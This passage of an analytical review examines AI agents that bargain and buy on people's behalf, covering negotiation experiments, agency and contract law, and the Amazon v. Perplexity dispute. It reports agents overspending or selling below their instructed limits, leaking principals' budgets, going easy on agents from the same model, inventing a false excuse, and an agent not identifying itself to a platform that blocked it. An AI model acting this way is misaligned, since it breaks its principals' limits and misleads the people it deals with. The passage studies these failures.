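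Agents also had trouble with top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Honesty is a dominant strategy there, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was typically honest only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In some versions of the job market, fewer than half the matches were efficient for the applicants, although honest rankings would always have made them so. Agents were about 4 percentage points less honest when the market was described as being about jobs rather than schools or nurseries, even though the rules, and therefore a principal's best ranking, were the same.

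Hoshino and colleagues noticed that the mechanism's name and dominant strategy sometimes appeared in the agents' reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. Part of the agents' success may therefore come from descriptions of these well-known mechanisms in their training data. Agents could submit less honest rankings in a market with unfamiliar rules, even if its designer has proved that honesty is the best strategy.

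### Advising, coaching and acting alone

A capable agent can only help a principal who lets it act. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, recruited 243 people to play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and had private values for each colour. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. Every participant played three games, each with a different form of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

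- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it.

Participants could choose on every turn whether to use the help. Afterwards, 44 per cent said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted no help. Many of those who chose the adviser said they liked staying in control. They had little reason to trust the delegate, since the instructions deliberately left out how well the model played.

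In an earlier experiment, groups without AI obtained 53.7 per cent of the maximum possible gain. Groups with the delegate available obtained about 8 percentage points more. The adviser and the coach made no clear difference. Zhu, Thain and colleagues conclude that people prefer help that benefits them less, and that it benefits them less because they filter out the model's best ideas.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The delegate's effect has a p-value of 0.033 by itself, but 0.10 after correcting for the testing of three forms of help. The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so access to AI was not randomly assigned, though recruitment and pay were the same. The effect is also surprisingly large. In simulations where the model played all three positions, it obtained 59.5 per cent of the maximum. Groups with access to the delegate did slightly better, even though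 they used it for only about half of their proposals. People and agents may complement each other, or the estimate may be partly due to luck.

The trade data also fit the filter explanation poorly. Players did edit 29 per cent of the adviser's proposals, usually to make the trade smaller, and only 31 per cent changed their offer after the coach's feedback. But accepted proposals made with AI help were about as numerous in adviser games as in delegate games, and created about as much value (3.20 and 3.29). The difference between the games came mostly from proposals that players made without AI, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Time pressure may also have contributed. The model took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to think about its advice, while the delegate needed no further attention.

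A delegate can increase the group's gain without serving its own principal well. In delegate games, players who never used AI for a proposal achieved 21.8 per cent of the maximum gain on average, compared with 20.1 per cent for those who did. Zhu, Thain and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the delegates did not exploit anybody. It might equally mean that the delegates proposed generous trades that left their own principals worse off. Since players chose whether to use the delegate, the better bargainers may also have declined it, as the researchers acknowledge.

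### Keeping to a limit

Principals who hand over the decision usually set a limit, and some agents ignore it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave each buyer's agent one of five budgets and told it to reject any price above that budget. They told the seller's agent never to sell below the wholesale price. For a laptop that costs 1,000 retail and 800 wholesale, the budgets would range from 640 to 1,200. With a budget of 640, no price satisfies both agents' instructions, so any sale means that at least one of them broke its instructions.

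Some buyers' agents spent more than their principals had, and some sellers' agents sold at a loss. Buyers' agents sometimes paid more than the retail price given in their prompt. As sellers, GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen2.5-7B closed more deals than average at every budget, including the lowest, where any deal required the buyer's agent to overspend or the seller's agent to sell at a loss.

Buyers' agents also gave in sooner when they had large budgets, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price, and got larger discounts on the same products when they had less to spend. Part of this difference is automatic, because an agent that respects a low limit can't complete an expensive purchase. But if agents treat a limit partly as a target, a principal can gain by stating a limit below her real one, at the risk of losing some purchases she would have wanted.

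Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, a limit that takes some arithmetic to apply, and measured how often they breached it. A retailer's agent that fails to account for unsold goods would expect 80 units to bring in 4,800 instead of 4,560, and might agree to pay 4,700. The newest and largest models accepted no loss-making contracts in the 720 negotiations where each bargained with itself. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and 19.2 per cent for the weakest.

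Nearly all of these failures came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which had failure rates of 36.2 and 20.0 per cent. They are the only two of the nine models that don't reason step by step before answering, but they are also the oldest, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning or general progress solved the problem. Four in five of the errors were retailers paying more than they could expect to earn, which is the harder limit to calculate.

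Even the best models occasionally agreed to loss-making deals with unfamiliar opponents. In 1,440 negotiations between different companies' leading models, three ended in a loss for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, a firm that automated 100,000 such negotiations would end up with about 200 loss-making contracts.

An agent may exceed its mandate because it miscalculates or because it disregards the instruction. Liang and Xu treat these as equivalent in practice, since a separate program that checks the profit before anyone signs would catch both. A budget is even easier to check, because the program only has to compare two numbers. The program can't check a limit that depends on facts it doesn't have, such as whether the principal already owns the snowboard.

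### Confidences and candour

In *Project Deal*, one participant's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to 100 dollars, its principal's whole budget. The seller's agent asked for 75 dollars, and they settled on 65. Another participant let her agent buy itself a present for less than 5 dollars. It offered 3 dollars for a bag of ping-pong balls and mentioned the 5-dollar limit in the same message. Both buying agents ran on models from the company that designed the experiment, and they disclosed spending limits that a careful bargainer would keep private.

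Neither disclosure seems to have cost the buyers much, because the sellers' agents didn't exploit what they learned. The agent selling the ping-pong balls replied enthusiastically that they would be going to "a fellow Claude", though its principal might have preferred another dollar or two. If agents go easy on others that run on the same model, the sellers' agents are not fully loyal to their principals, and their leniency hides the carelessness of the buyers' agents. A few friendly exchanges among colleagues can't show how common this is, and Anthropic points out that it did not make the market especially competitive. Announcing a budget would cost a buyer more against an agent that exploited whatever it learned. As in the experiment with secure hardware, an agent has to judge for itself when disclosure is safe, unless its principal gives it a rule.

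Zhu, Sun and colleagues did give their buyers' agents a rule not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but the agents still had to judge when revealing it was necessary.

Agents also said things that weren't true. While arranging for somebody to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent in *Project Deal* apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. The false excuse served no purpose in the negotiation, but it may embarrass a principal who has to meet the other side afterwards. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person writing online.

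Agents were also less than candid in ways that were more useful to the principal. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare agents' messages to each other with their private reasoning, and it found agents that appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning only about their own profit. This isn't lying, and human negotiators often do it. How often agents did it depended on the model and the role, with Google's models doing it more as sellers and Alibaba's more as buyers.

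A firm that doesn't trust its agent's messages can forbid them. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the share of the possible gain achieved fell from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent. These losses are modest, given that the restriction removes most opportunities to leak information or make things up. But it also changed how the two sides split the gain. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent.

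### Agents with nobody else to serve

In all five experiments, agents had little reason to serve anybody but their principals. No seller paid a commission, and no supplier stood to earn more from one deal than from another. The experiments with sponsored books and flights did create conflicts of interest, but their assistants gave advice and did not bargain. Researchers could study such conflicts in bargaining by running the supply-chain game twice, with and without a line in the prompt that favours a particular supplier. The difference in the retailer's profit would measure the cost of disloyalty, which the retailer could compare with the cost of incompetence.

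Only *Project Deal* properly tested whether agents knew what their principals wanted. In the matching experiment, a job seeker's agent received her exact ranking, so its 95 per cent honesty doesn't show whether it could have worked out that ranking from a conversation. The opponents were also fairly harmless, since none had instructions to trick an agent into revealing its prompt or to plant commands in a message. Anthropic expects both tactics to become a problem in real markets.

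The human participants had little at stake, and the other participants had nothing at stake. The colleagues each had $100 to spend, and players of the chip game earned an average bonus of $4.50. A principal with more to lose might spend more than ten minutes briefing her agent, or refuse to let it sign anything.

Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models in these experiments, and stronger ones have appeared since. In Dube's auction test of July 2026, most of the 25 models, including the newer Claude Fable 5, found the textbook bid. Loss-making contracts have also nearly disappeared among stronger models. Together, these results suggest that agents are becoming less likely to make incompetent decisions in simple, well-specified deals. But an agent could not have learned through better arithmetic that its principal already had a snowboard, and an agent that favours its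 supplier will do so more effectively if it bargains well.

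## Who authorises an agent's actions

A deal made by an agent is worth little to the other side unless the principal has to honour it. Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to buy a printer for at most 200. The law has to settle whether the agent's acceptance counts as hers, and whether a shop can keep the agent off its website. The shop also needs a way to check whom the agent is buying for and what she has authorised it to do.

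The answers can differ. If the shop bans software and the agent gets in unnoticed, its order at 180 may still be a valid contract. If the shop welcomes agents, the agent may place an order at 240 that its principal never allowed. Or the principal may have approved a purchase that the shop rejects because it can't confirm her approval.

### How a human agent binds a principal

US courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a summary of the common law of agency that has no legal force of its own. Under the *Restatement*, actual authority depends on what a human agent reasonably believes his principal wants. Apparent authority exists if the other side reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and if this belief comes from something the principal said or did.

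Suppose a café owner introduces her manager to suppliers as the person who does her buying, but privately forbids him to spend more than 1,000 on an order. He orders coffee for 1,040 from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. The manager had no actual authority to place the order, since he knew she had forbidden it, but he had apparent authority, so she must pay. She can claim her loss from him. If the supplier had known about the limit, she would not have to pay.

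She would also owe nothing if a stranger had phoned the supplier and pretended to be her manager, because nobody gains apparent authority just by claiming to be authorised. The stranger himself would have to compensate the supplier. A principal therefore bears the risk of limits she keeps secret, but anyone who takes an agent at his word does so at their own risk.

An AI system is not an agent in this legal sense, because agency is a relationship between persons and both have to agree to it. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The café owner can't sue a program for exceeding her limit, and a program that makes a deal without authority has no money to compensate the supplier. It is also unclear what it would mean for software to reasonably believe that it has permission.

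### Software as the principal's tool

Electronic-contracting law avoids these difficulties by treating what the software does as an act of the person who uses it. The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the Act, which appears in Massachusetts law as the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the terms they reached. It also allows a person to form a contract with somebody else's electronic agent. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* contains the same rules and leaves the contract's terms to the ordinary law that applies to it.

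Section 14 of the Act removes the objection that nobody read the contract. Another section determines whose contract it is by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters treated the acts of a person's software as the person's own. If a shop's computer reorders paper whenever stocks run low, the shop has ordered the paper. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw software that learns from experience and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to it.

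The Act gives more protection to people who shop for themselves than to people who send agents. Suppose a man dealing with a shop's software types 1,000 instead of 100, and the software gives him no chance to correct the mistake. He can escape the order if he promptly reports the error, returns the goods as instructed and has not benefited from them. If his own AI agent makes the same mistake, he can't use this rule and has to rely on any security procedure he and the shop agreed on, or on the general law of mistake.

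UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but the text has no force until a country enacts it. The published version, which includes a guide for legislators, treats AI systems as tools with no will or legal personality (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 5 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

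It isn't always obvious who authorised an agent's action, particularly when a platform lends a shopper its own agent. Under the guide, it is whoever has the strongest link to the action, taking into account who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. If an employee uses an AI agent to buy for a company, the ordinary law of agency still determines whether the employee could bind the company.

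UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution from liability, which other law governs, and from authentication, which means checking that a message came from a particular person. A shop that receives an order in a woman's name knows that her agent's orders count as hers, but it still has to find out whether the agent that sent the order is hers.

### When a principal can disown a deal

Under these rules, a limit gives a principal little protection if the other side never saw it. The printer order at 240 is attributable to her even though she told the agent to stop at 200. This matters in practice because some agents overspend in experiments.

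Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can leave out, creates an exception for unexpected actions. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. Suppose the agent offers 18,000 for a printer that the shop lists at 180. The shop should realise that something has gone wrong, so it can't hold her to the offer. The exception helps less when the agent breaches a limit at an ordinary price. If the agent pays 240 for a printer that usually costs about that much, the shop has no reason to suspect anything.

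Showing the shop the limit would help her, though perhaps less than it would help the café owner. A supplier who knows that a human agent is exceeding his powers can't claim to have believed he was acting within them. But article 8 applies only if the principal could not reasonably have expected the breach, whatever the other side knew. The guide suggests that the information available to her about the system's design and operation may be relevant, even though she might not readily understand it. If a developer warns customers that its agent sometimes ignores budgets, she will find it harder to argue that she could not have expected the overspending.

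Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on which automated actions count and what happens after an error. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not yet approved their May 2026 draft. It adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

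### Amazon v. Perplexity

A principal's permission doesn't settle whether a platform must admit her agent. In the United States, the main test so far is a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company that released the Comet browser in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders.

The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that it would not allow Perplexity's agents into the store. Amazon couldn't easily keep them out, because Perplexity chose not to use the browser's user-agent string, a line of text in its requests, to show when a user had activated an AI agent. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string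 after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. It also sued under a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company can sue if the access costs it at least $5,000 within a year. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon also alleged that the Assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing, and that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and exposed private account information by sending it to Perplexity's servers.

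Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case is in progress. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Her injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data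 they had collected. The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Chesney had asked whose permission mattered, but Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is neither. Perplexity is an organisation, but its servers exchanged data only with the user's computer, not directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as her tool.

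The 2016 decision did not settle the point, because its judges assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook, and they mostly discussed authorisation. The court also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping it. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to criminal liability for shopping in this way.

Amazon had also argued that the Assistant might serve its principals, the customers, badly by not finding them the best price, delivery method or product, and that this harmed Amazon's reputation. The court found the harm too speculative to justify an injunction, partly because customers had chosen to use the Assistant and it was unclear whom they would blame.

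Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The lawsuit can continue in the lower court.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity might count as accessing Amazon if other evidence showed that the company exercised more control over the Assistant. It also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence.

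The decision may depend on where the software runs. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so her browser contacts Amazon. Another company might run the whole agent on its own servers and log in with her password. She would notice little difference, but the company's servers would be contacting Amazon's directly, and the court's reasoning might not protect the company.

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents either. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If it is customers who access the site, Amazon's natural next step is to enforce those terms against them, for instance by closing their accounts. A shopper could therefore lose her account for using an agent that its supplier remains free to offer. Amazon can also try to block agents by technical means, if it can recognise them.

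The ruling fits the contract rules, which also treat an agent as its user's tool. On this view, Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking laws, and whatever the Assistant does on Amazon is likely to count as the user's own act, including placing an order she would not have placed herself.

### Who should control access

Economists are more interested in who should have the power to exclude an agent from a website than in the legal question of who is accessing it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use her existing account privileges. She can revoke this authority at any time. The proxy acts in her name without becoming a new account holder, and it can't do anything that she couldn't do herself. The right doesn't determine whether she may use the platform at all.

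The paper asks whether the platform, the user or a certification regime should have residual control over such proxies, meaning the power to decide whatever a contract doesn't settle. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in the 1980s that who holds this power affects how much people invest, because the holder can demand a larger share of the gains later.

Suppose a developer can spend 6 to build a shopping agent that would create a value of 10 on one platform. If the platform can exclude the agent, it can wait until the developer has spent the money and then demand half of that value. The developer would be left with 5, which is less than it spent, so a developer that foresees this never builds the agent. If users decide which agents to admit, the developer can expect to recover its costs.

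The same logic can favour the platform. Suppose it can spend 6 on product reviews that would bring in 10 from advertising to visitors. If half the visitors send agents that ignore advertisements, the reviews would bring in only 5, so the platform doesn't commission them, even though the agents would have used them. A certification regime might protect both investments by making platforms admit any agent that meets published conditions, which could include a fee. The result would depend on who wrote those conditions, since a large platform might get them drafted to suit its own agent.

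*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms should let people delegate to AI agents. One objection is that platforms are allowed to stop customers from sharing access with another person. The paper replies that a friend who borrows a subscription might otherwise have bought one, whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit from what it reads and would never have been a customer. On this view, a platform should be as neutral about agents as it is about browsers.

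The reply works for subscriptions but less well for a shop that sells advertising. Amazon keeps the agent as a customer but loses the chance to show advertisements to the person who sent it. An agent's supplier may also benefit even if the agent doesn't, for example when the agent collects training data for the supplier. The paper treats this as wrong because it limits delegation to what the user has authorised.

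Transparency is another of the paper's principles, but agents have little reason to identify themselves if doing so gets them excluded, as Perplexity's missing user-agent string illustrates. A rule that agents must identify themselves would be easier to enforce if platforms had to admit those that did, but platforms might then be unable to keep out harmful ones. Shops could also reward openness, for example by accepting larger orders from agents that prove whom they represent.

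### A signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, gives an agent one way to prove that the buyer authorised its actions. It relies on digital signatures. The buyer's device combines a secret key with a record of the authorisation to produce a code, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If somebody changes the record's price limit from 200 to 300, the check fails.

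In the original version, the procedure depends on whether the buyer is present when the purchase is made. If she is, the agent assembles a basket and the shop signs the items and the price, committing itself to the offer. She then reviews the basket and signs it too, which creates a record called a cart mandate. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, which describes what she wants, the conditions and when her permission expires. The agent can buy once it finds something that fits. A separate payment mandate tells the bank or card network that an AI agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

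A valid signature proves that somebody with the key approved this exact record, but not that it was the buyer, since a thief or a child may have had her phone. It also doesn't prove that she still wants the purchase. If she bought a printer herself that morning, the agent will buy her another unless she cancels the mandate and the shop checks for cancellations.

An intent mandate can also misdescribe what the buyer wants, because it can include the agent's own summary of her request. Suppose she asks for a printer that is "cheap to run", meaning that the ink is inexpensive, and the agent writes down "low energy use". If she signs without reading carefully, the shop has a signed mandate that contains the agent's mistake. A cart mandate is safer because she sees the actual printer, but she has to be there to approve it.

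A signature also can't show that the agent was loyal. If the agent finds the same printer at 150 and 195 and chooses the more expensive one because that shop pays the agent's supplier a commission, the purchase still fits a mandate to spend up to 200. The signed record would help an investigator establish what the buyer had allowed, but it wouldn't include the cheaper offer.

A signed limit can also weaken the buyer's position if the agents bargain. If she signs a mandate for up to 200, the shop can rely on it only if it knows that the price is within the limit, but a shop that sees the limit has less reason to accept 160. A payment company could check the limit instead and tell the shop only whether the agreed price is within it. In other cases, the buyer might want the shop to see a low limit, as a commitment not to pay more. A signed limit of 160 is weak evidence of such a commitment,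 because she can sign a second mandate for 200 if the talks fail.

### What authority changes in a model of trade

Most models of bilateral trade assume that a deal takes effect once both sides accept. Suppose a seller's cost is 4 and a buyer's agent offers 5. If the sale goes through, the seller gains 1. With probability q, the buyer repudiates the deal by claiming that she never authorised it, and the seller loses 2 on shipping, restocking and missed sales. The seller should accept only if

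(1 − q) × 1 ≥ q × 2,

which means that q may not exceed 1/3. At a higher risk the seller refuses an offer above cost, even if the agent knows exactly what the buyer wants and bargains perfectly. What matters is the risk the seller perceives, so honest buyers lose deals if sellers can't tell their agents from unreliable ones.

Verification is valuable when it lets a seller accept offers it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the seller gains 1 from each offer the buyer honours and loses 2 from each one the buyer repudiates, and that four of every ten offers will be repudiated. Accepting all ten would gain the seller 6 and lose 8, so it accepts none. If a signature check identifies all four, the seller accepts the other six and gains 6, so the check is worth up to 0.6 per offer. If the check misses one of the four, perhaps because a thief signed with the buyer's key, the gain falls to 4.

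A seller might also try to charge more for the risk. With a fixed q, a high enough price always covers it. At q = 1/2, for instance, a price of 6 is just sufficient. But buyers are more likely to repudiate expensive deals. Suppose an agent accepts any price without knowing its principal's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 7, and she repudiates whenever the price is above her value. At a price p in that range, q is (p − 4)/3 and the seller's expected gain is

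(p − 4)(5 − p)/3.

The seller's average profit is positive only for prices between 4 and 5, and peaks at about 0.08 when the price is 4.50. At a price of 6, two buyers in three repudiate the deal and the seller loses 0.67 on average. When an agent doesn't know what its principal wants and she can repudiate freely, raising the price soon reduces the seller's profit.

A law that always binds the buyer reduces q to zero, but she then bears the risk. Suppose the printer is worth 3 to her and she tells her agent to pay no more than that, but it agrees to 5. The seller gains 1 and she loses 2, so the deal violates individual rationality, because she would have been better off not taking part. She may tolerate an occasional loss if the agent usually serves her well. If it normally gains her 1 per purchase and makes a deal like this one with probability r, using it is worthwhile only if (1 − r) is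 at least 2r. So r may not exceed 1/3, the same as the seller's limit for q. If r is higher, she stops using the agent and the seller loses her business anyway.

In the model, when a platform excludes an agent, the agent's message never reaches the mechanism, so its principal gets the same outcome as if she had stayed out, unless she is willing to shop for herself. Exclusion forces nobody into a bad deal, but a buyer who values the good at 6 and a seller whose cost is 4 forgo a combined gain of 2 if they don't trade.

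The law can also let the buyer cancel if she compensates the seller. Suppose she has to pay 3, which covers the seller's loss of 2 and the missing profit of 1. The seller then gains 1 whether or not she cancels. She keeps the printer if it is worth more than 2 to her, because she then loses less than 3 by keeping it, and cancels if it is worth less. This choice is also best for the two of them together. If the printer is worth only 1 to her, keeping it loses them 3 in total, because it cost the seller 4, while cancelling loses them 2.

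Compensation caps the buyer's loss at 3, but she is still worse off than if she had never used the agent. The agent's supplier could cover that loss. In the example where the printer is worth 3 to her, this would take a payment of 2, and the seller would keep a gain of 1. A supplier that had to cover such losses would have a good reason to make the agent check that the price is within the limit before accepting. UNCITRAL's model law neither creates nor affects any claim a user may have against a supplier, and a supplier's terms of service may try to exclude such claims.

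## How much unfaithfulness the conclusions tolerate

No real AI agent is perfectly faithful, so economists who model markets of AI agents need to know how much unfaithfulness their conclusions can tolerate. Some conclusions weaken gradually as agents become less faithful, while others fail if agents are even slightly unfaithful.

### Agents that are nearly in equilibrium

The conclusion that principals should be honest with their agents weakens gradually. Suppose the agents in a mechanism play an approximate equilibrium with error ε, meaning that no principal, whatever her type, could raise her expected gain by more than ε if her agent sent a different message. Dube proves that no principal can then gain more than ε by misreporting to her agent, because a false report can only make the agent send a different message. Dube calls this result inheritance, since the principals' incentive to be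 honest comes from the quality of their agents' play. If ε is zero, the result is the revelation principle.

If both agents in the two-bidder pay-your-bid auction bid 55 per cent of the reported value instead of the equilibrium half, a principal with value v who reports honestly expects to gain 0.45v². The best bid against this rival, v/2, would earn her about 0.4545v². The most she can gain by understating her value, ε, is therefore about 0.0045, the difference when v is 1. If both agents bid 60 per cent, ε rises to about 0.017. If they bid the full value, it is 0.25.

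Even when ε is small, principals can do noticeably worse than they would with faithful agents. A principal with a value of 1 expects 0.45 when both agents bid 55 per cent of value, compared with 0.5 when both bid half. Her loss of 0.05 is eleven times ε, and she can't recover most of it by improving her own agent, because most of the loss comes from her rival's overbidding.

### Measuring the error

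A principal can't assume that ε is small. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no efficient method can find an equilibrium, or even a very close approximation, in every game. Zero-sum games are among the exceptions. In other games, agents get their strategies from training or experience, and somebody has to test how good those strategies are.

An exact test is often impractical too. The gain from lying to an agent depends on every combination of the other principals' types, and 50 principals with two possible types each have more than a million billion combinations. Dube proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can calculate the gain exactly in all cases.

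Testers can instead use samples to estimate the most a bidder can gain by lying. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) shows how to do this for people who bid for themselves. The tester draws a sample of the other bidders' types and chooses a grid of possible true values and reports, then calculates the average gain from each lie over the sample and takes the largest. The grid may miss the most profitable lie, because a bidder's payoff can jump when their bid passes the highest rival bid. Balcan and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid works under mild assumptions about how bidders' values vary. In a first-price auction, halving the error of the estimate takes roughly four times as many samples.

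Dube adapts the method to agents and proposes that testers issue certificates. Each certificate gives an upper bound on the gain from lying, the tester's confidence in that bound, the number of samples and a digital fingerprint of the agents' version. To estimate the gain to within 1 per cent of the largest possible payoff, a tester needs on the order of 10,000 samples times a factor that grows with the complexity of the agents' behaviour. This factor is modest for an automated bidder whose only setting is a multiplier. Dube does not calculate it for a language model that accepts free text.

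If the tester never tries the most profitable lie, the certificate understates the gain from lying, however much data she collects. Dube recommends an exact search when the agent's rule is simple enough, and otherwise a search from many starting points. Using many starting points makes the tester less likely to miss the most profitable lie but can't guarantee that she finds it, particularly since a user can phrase a request to a language model in endless ways.

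A certificate also covers only the kind of rivals the tester sampled. If rivals switch to different agents, it may no longer hold, even if the principal's own agent hasn't changed. Balcan and colleagues don't try to estimate how far a mechanism is from having dominant strategies, because that depends on the worst case, which a sample may not contain. The certificate doesn't cover loyalty either, since an agent that always bids 10 would pass.

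### When the model changes

A certificate applies to one version of a model, and developers update their models often, so Dube bounds how much an update can add to the gain from lying. Let n be the number of agents, Δ the largest change the update makes to any agent's message for any report, and L the most a principal's payoff can change per unit change in one message. The gain from lying then rises by at most 2LnΔ. The factor of 2 appears because the update can lower the payoff from honesty by up to LnΔ and raise the payoff from the best lie by up to the same amount.

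In the earlier first-price auction, the bidder values the item at 200 and the rival bid is uniform between 0 and 300. For bids up to 200, moving her bid by 1 changes her expected gain by at most 2/3. If an update to her agent alone moves its bids by up to 3, the bound loosens by 2 × 2/3 × 3 = 4, about an eighth of what the best bid earns. Her actual loss is much smaller, because bidding 97 or 103 instead of the best bid of 100 lowers her expected gain by only 0.03. The bound is loose because it has to allow for the worst possible update.

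A tester can build slack into the certificate and retest only when the accumulated drift would exceed it. With a slack of 8, the certificate would remain valid through two updates of this size, and the third would require a new test. The number of tests depends on the agents' total drift, not on how often developers update them.

This scheme needs payoffs that change smoothly with the bid, but auction payoffs can jump. If the rival bids exactly 100, raising the principal's bid from 99 to 101 raises the principal's gain from 0 to 99. Dube's smoothness condition applies to each outcome separately, so ordinary auctions violate it. Expected payoffs can still satisfy the condition when rivals' bids are spread out, as in the example, but the tester would have to check that they do.

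The choices of shopping agents can also change abruptly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had language models pick one of eight products on a mock shopping page, with the positions shuffled each time. When they replaced a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the favoured position moved from the bottom row of the page to the top. A shopper who had tested the preview would have needed to test again, but she would not have known this if the provider had made the change without telling her.

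### When the agent misjudges the principal's value

Errors also affect who trades and who gains from trading. The following calculation is a new illustration, not a published result. It uses the uniform case of bilateral trade, where a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c face a fixed price of 1/2.

Faithful agents trade if c is at most 1/2 and v is above 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. In those trades, v averages 3/4 and c averages 1/4, so the expected total gain is 1/4 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1/8. The buyer and the seller each get half of it, 1/16 or 0.0625.

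Now suppose the buyer's agent always overrates v by 0.2, so that it accepts whenever v is above 0.3. The seller's agent is still faithful and accepts half the time. The buyer's expected gain is

½ × ∫ (v − ½) dv from 0.3 to 1 = ½ × (0.125 − 0.02) = 0.0525.

The 0.02 comes from buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.5, who pay more than the object is worth to them. The seller would expect 0.125 if the buyer always accepted, but the buyer's agent accepts 70 per cent of the time, so the seller expects 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.0875. The total is 0.14.

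If the agent underrates v by 0.2, it accepts only when v is above 0.7. The buyer misses purchases that would have earned her the same 0.02, so she again expects 0.0525. The seller expects only 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375, and the total is 0.09. If the agent is equally likely to overrate or underrate v by 0.2, the buyer expects 0.0525 and the total is 0.115, the averages of the two cases.

| Error of the buyer's agent | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total gain | Purchases that cost more than v |
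|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0% |
| +0.2 or −0.2, equal chance | 0.0525 | 0.0625 | 0.115 | 20% |
| Always +0.2 | 0.0525 | 0.0875 | 0.140 | 29% |
| Always −0.2 | 0.0525 | 0.0375 | 0.090 | 0% |

Efficiency is poor evidence that agents serve their principals well. The agent that always overrates the object produces the largest total gain, even though it reduces the gain of its principal, the buyer, by a sixth. The fixed price prevents many worthwhile trades in which both v and c are below 1/2, and the agent's mistake brings some of them about.

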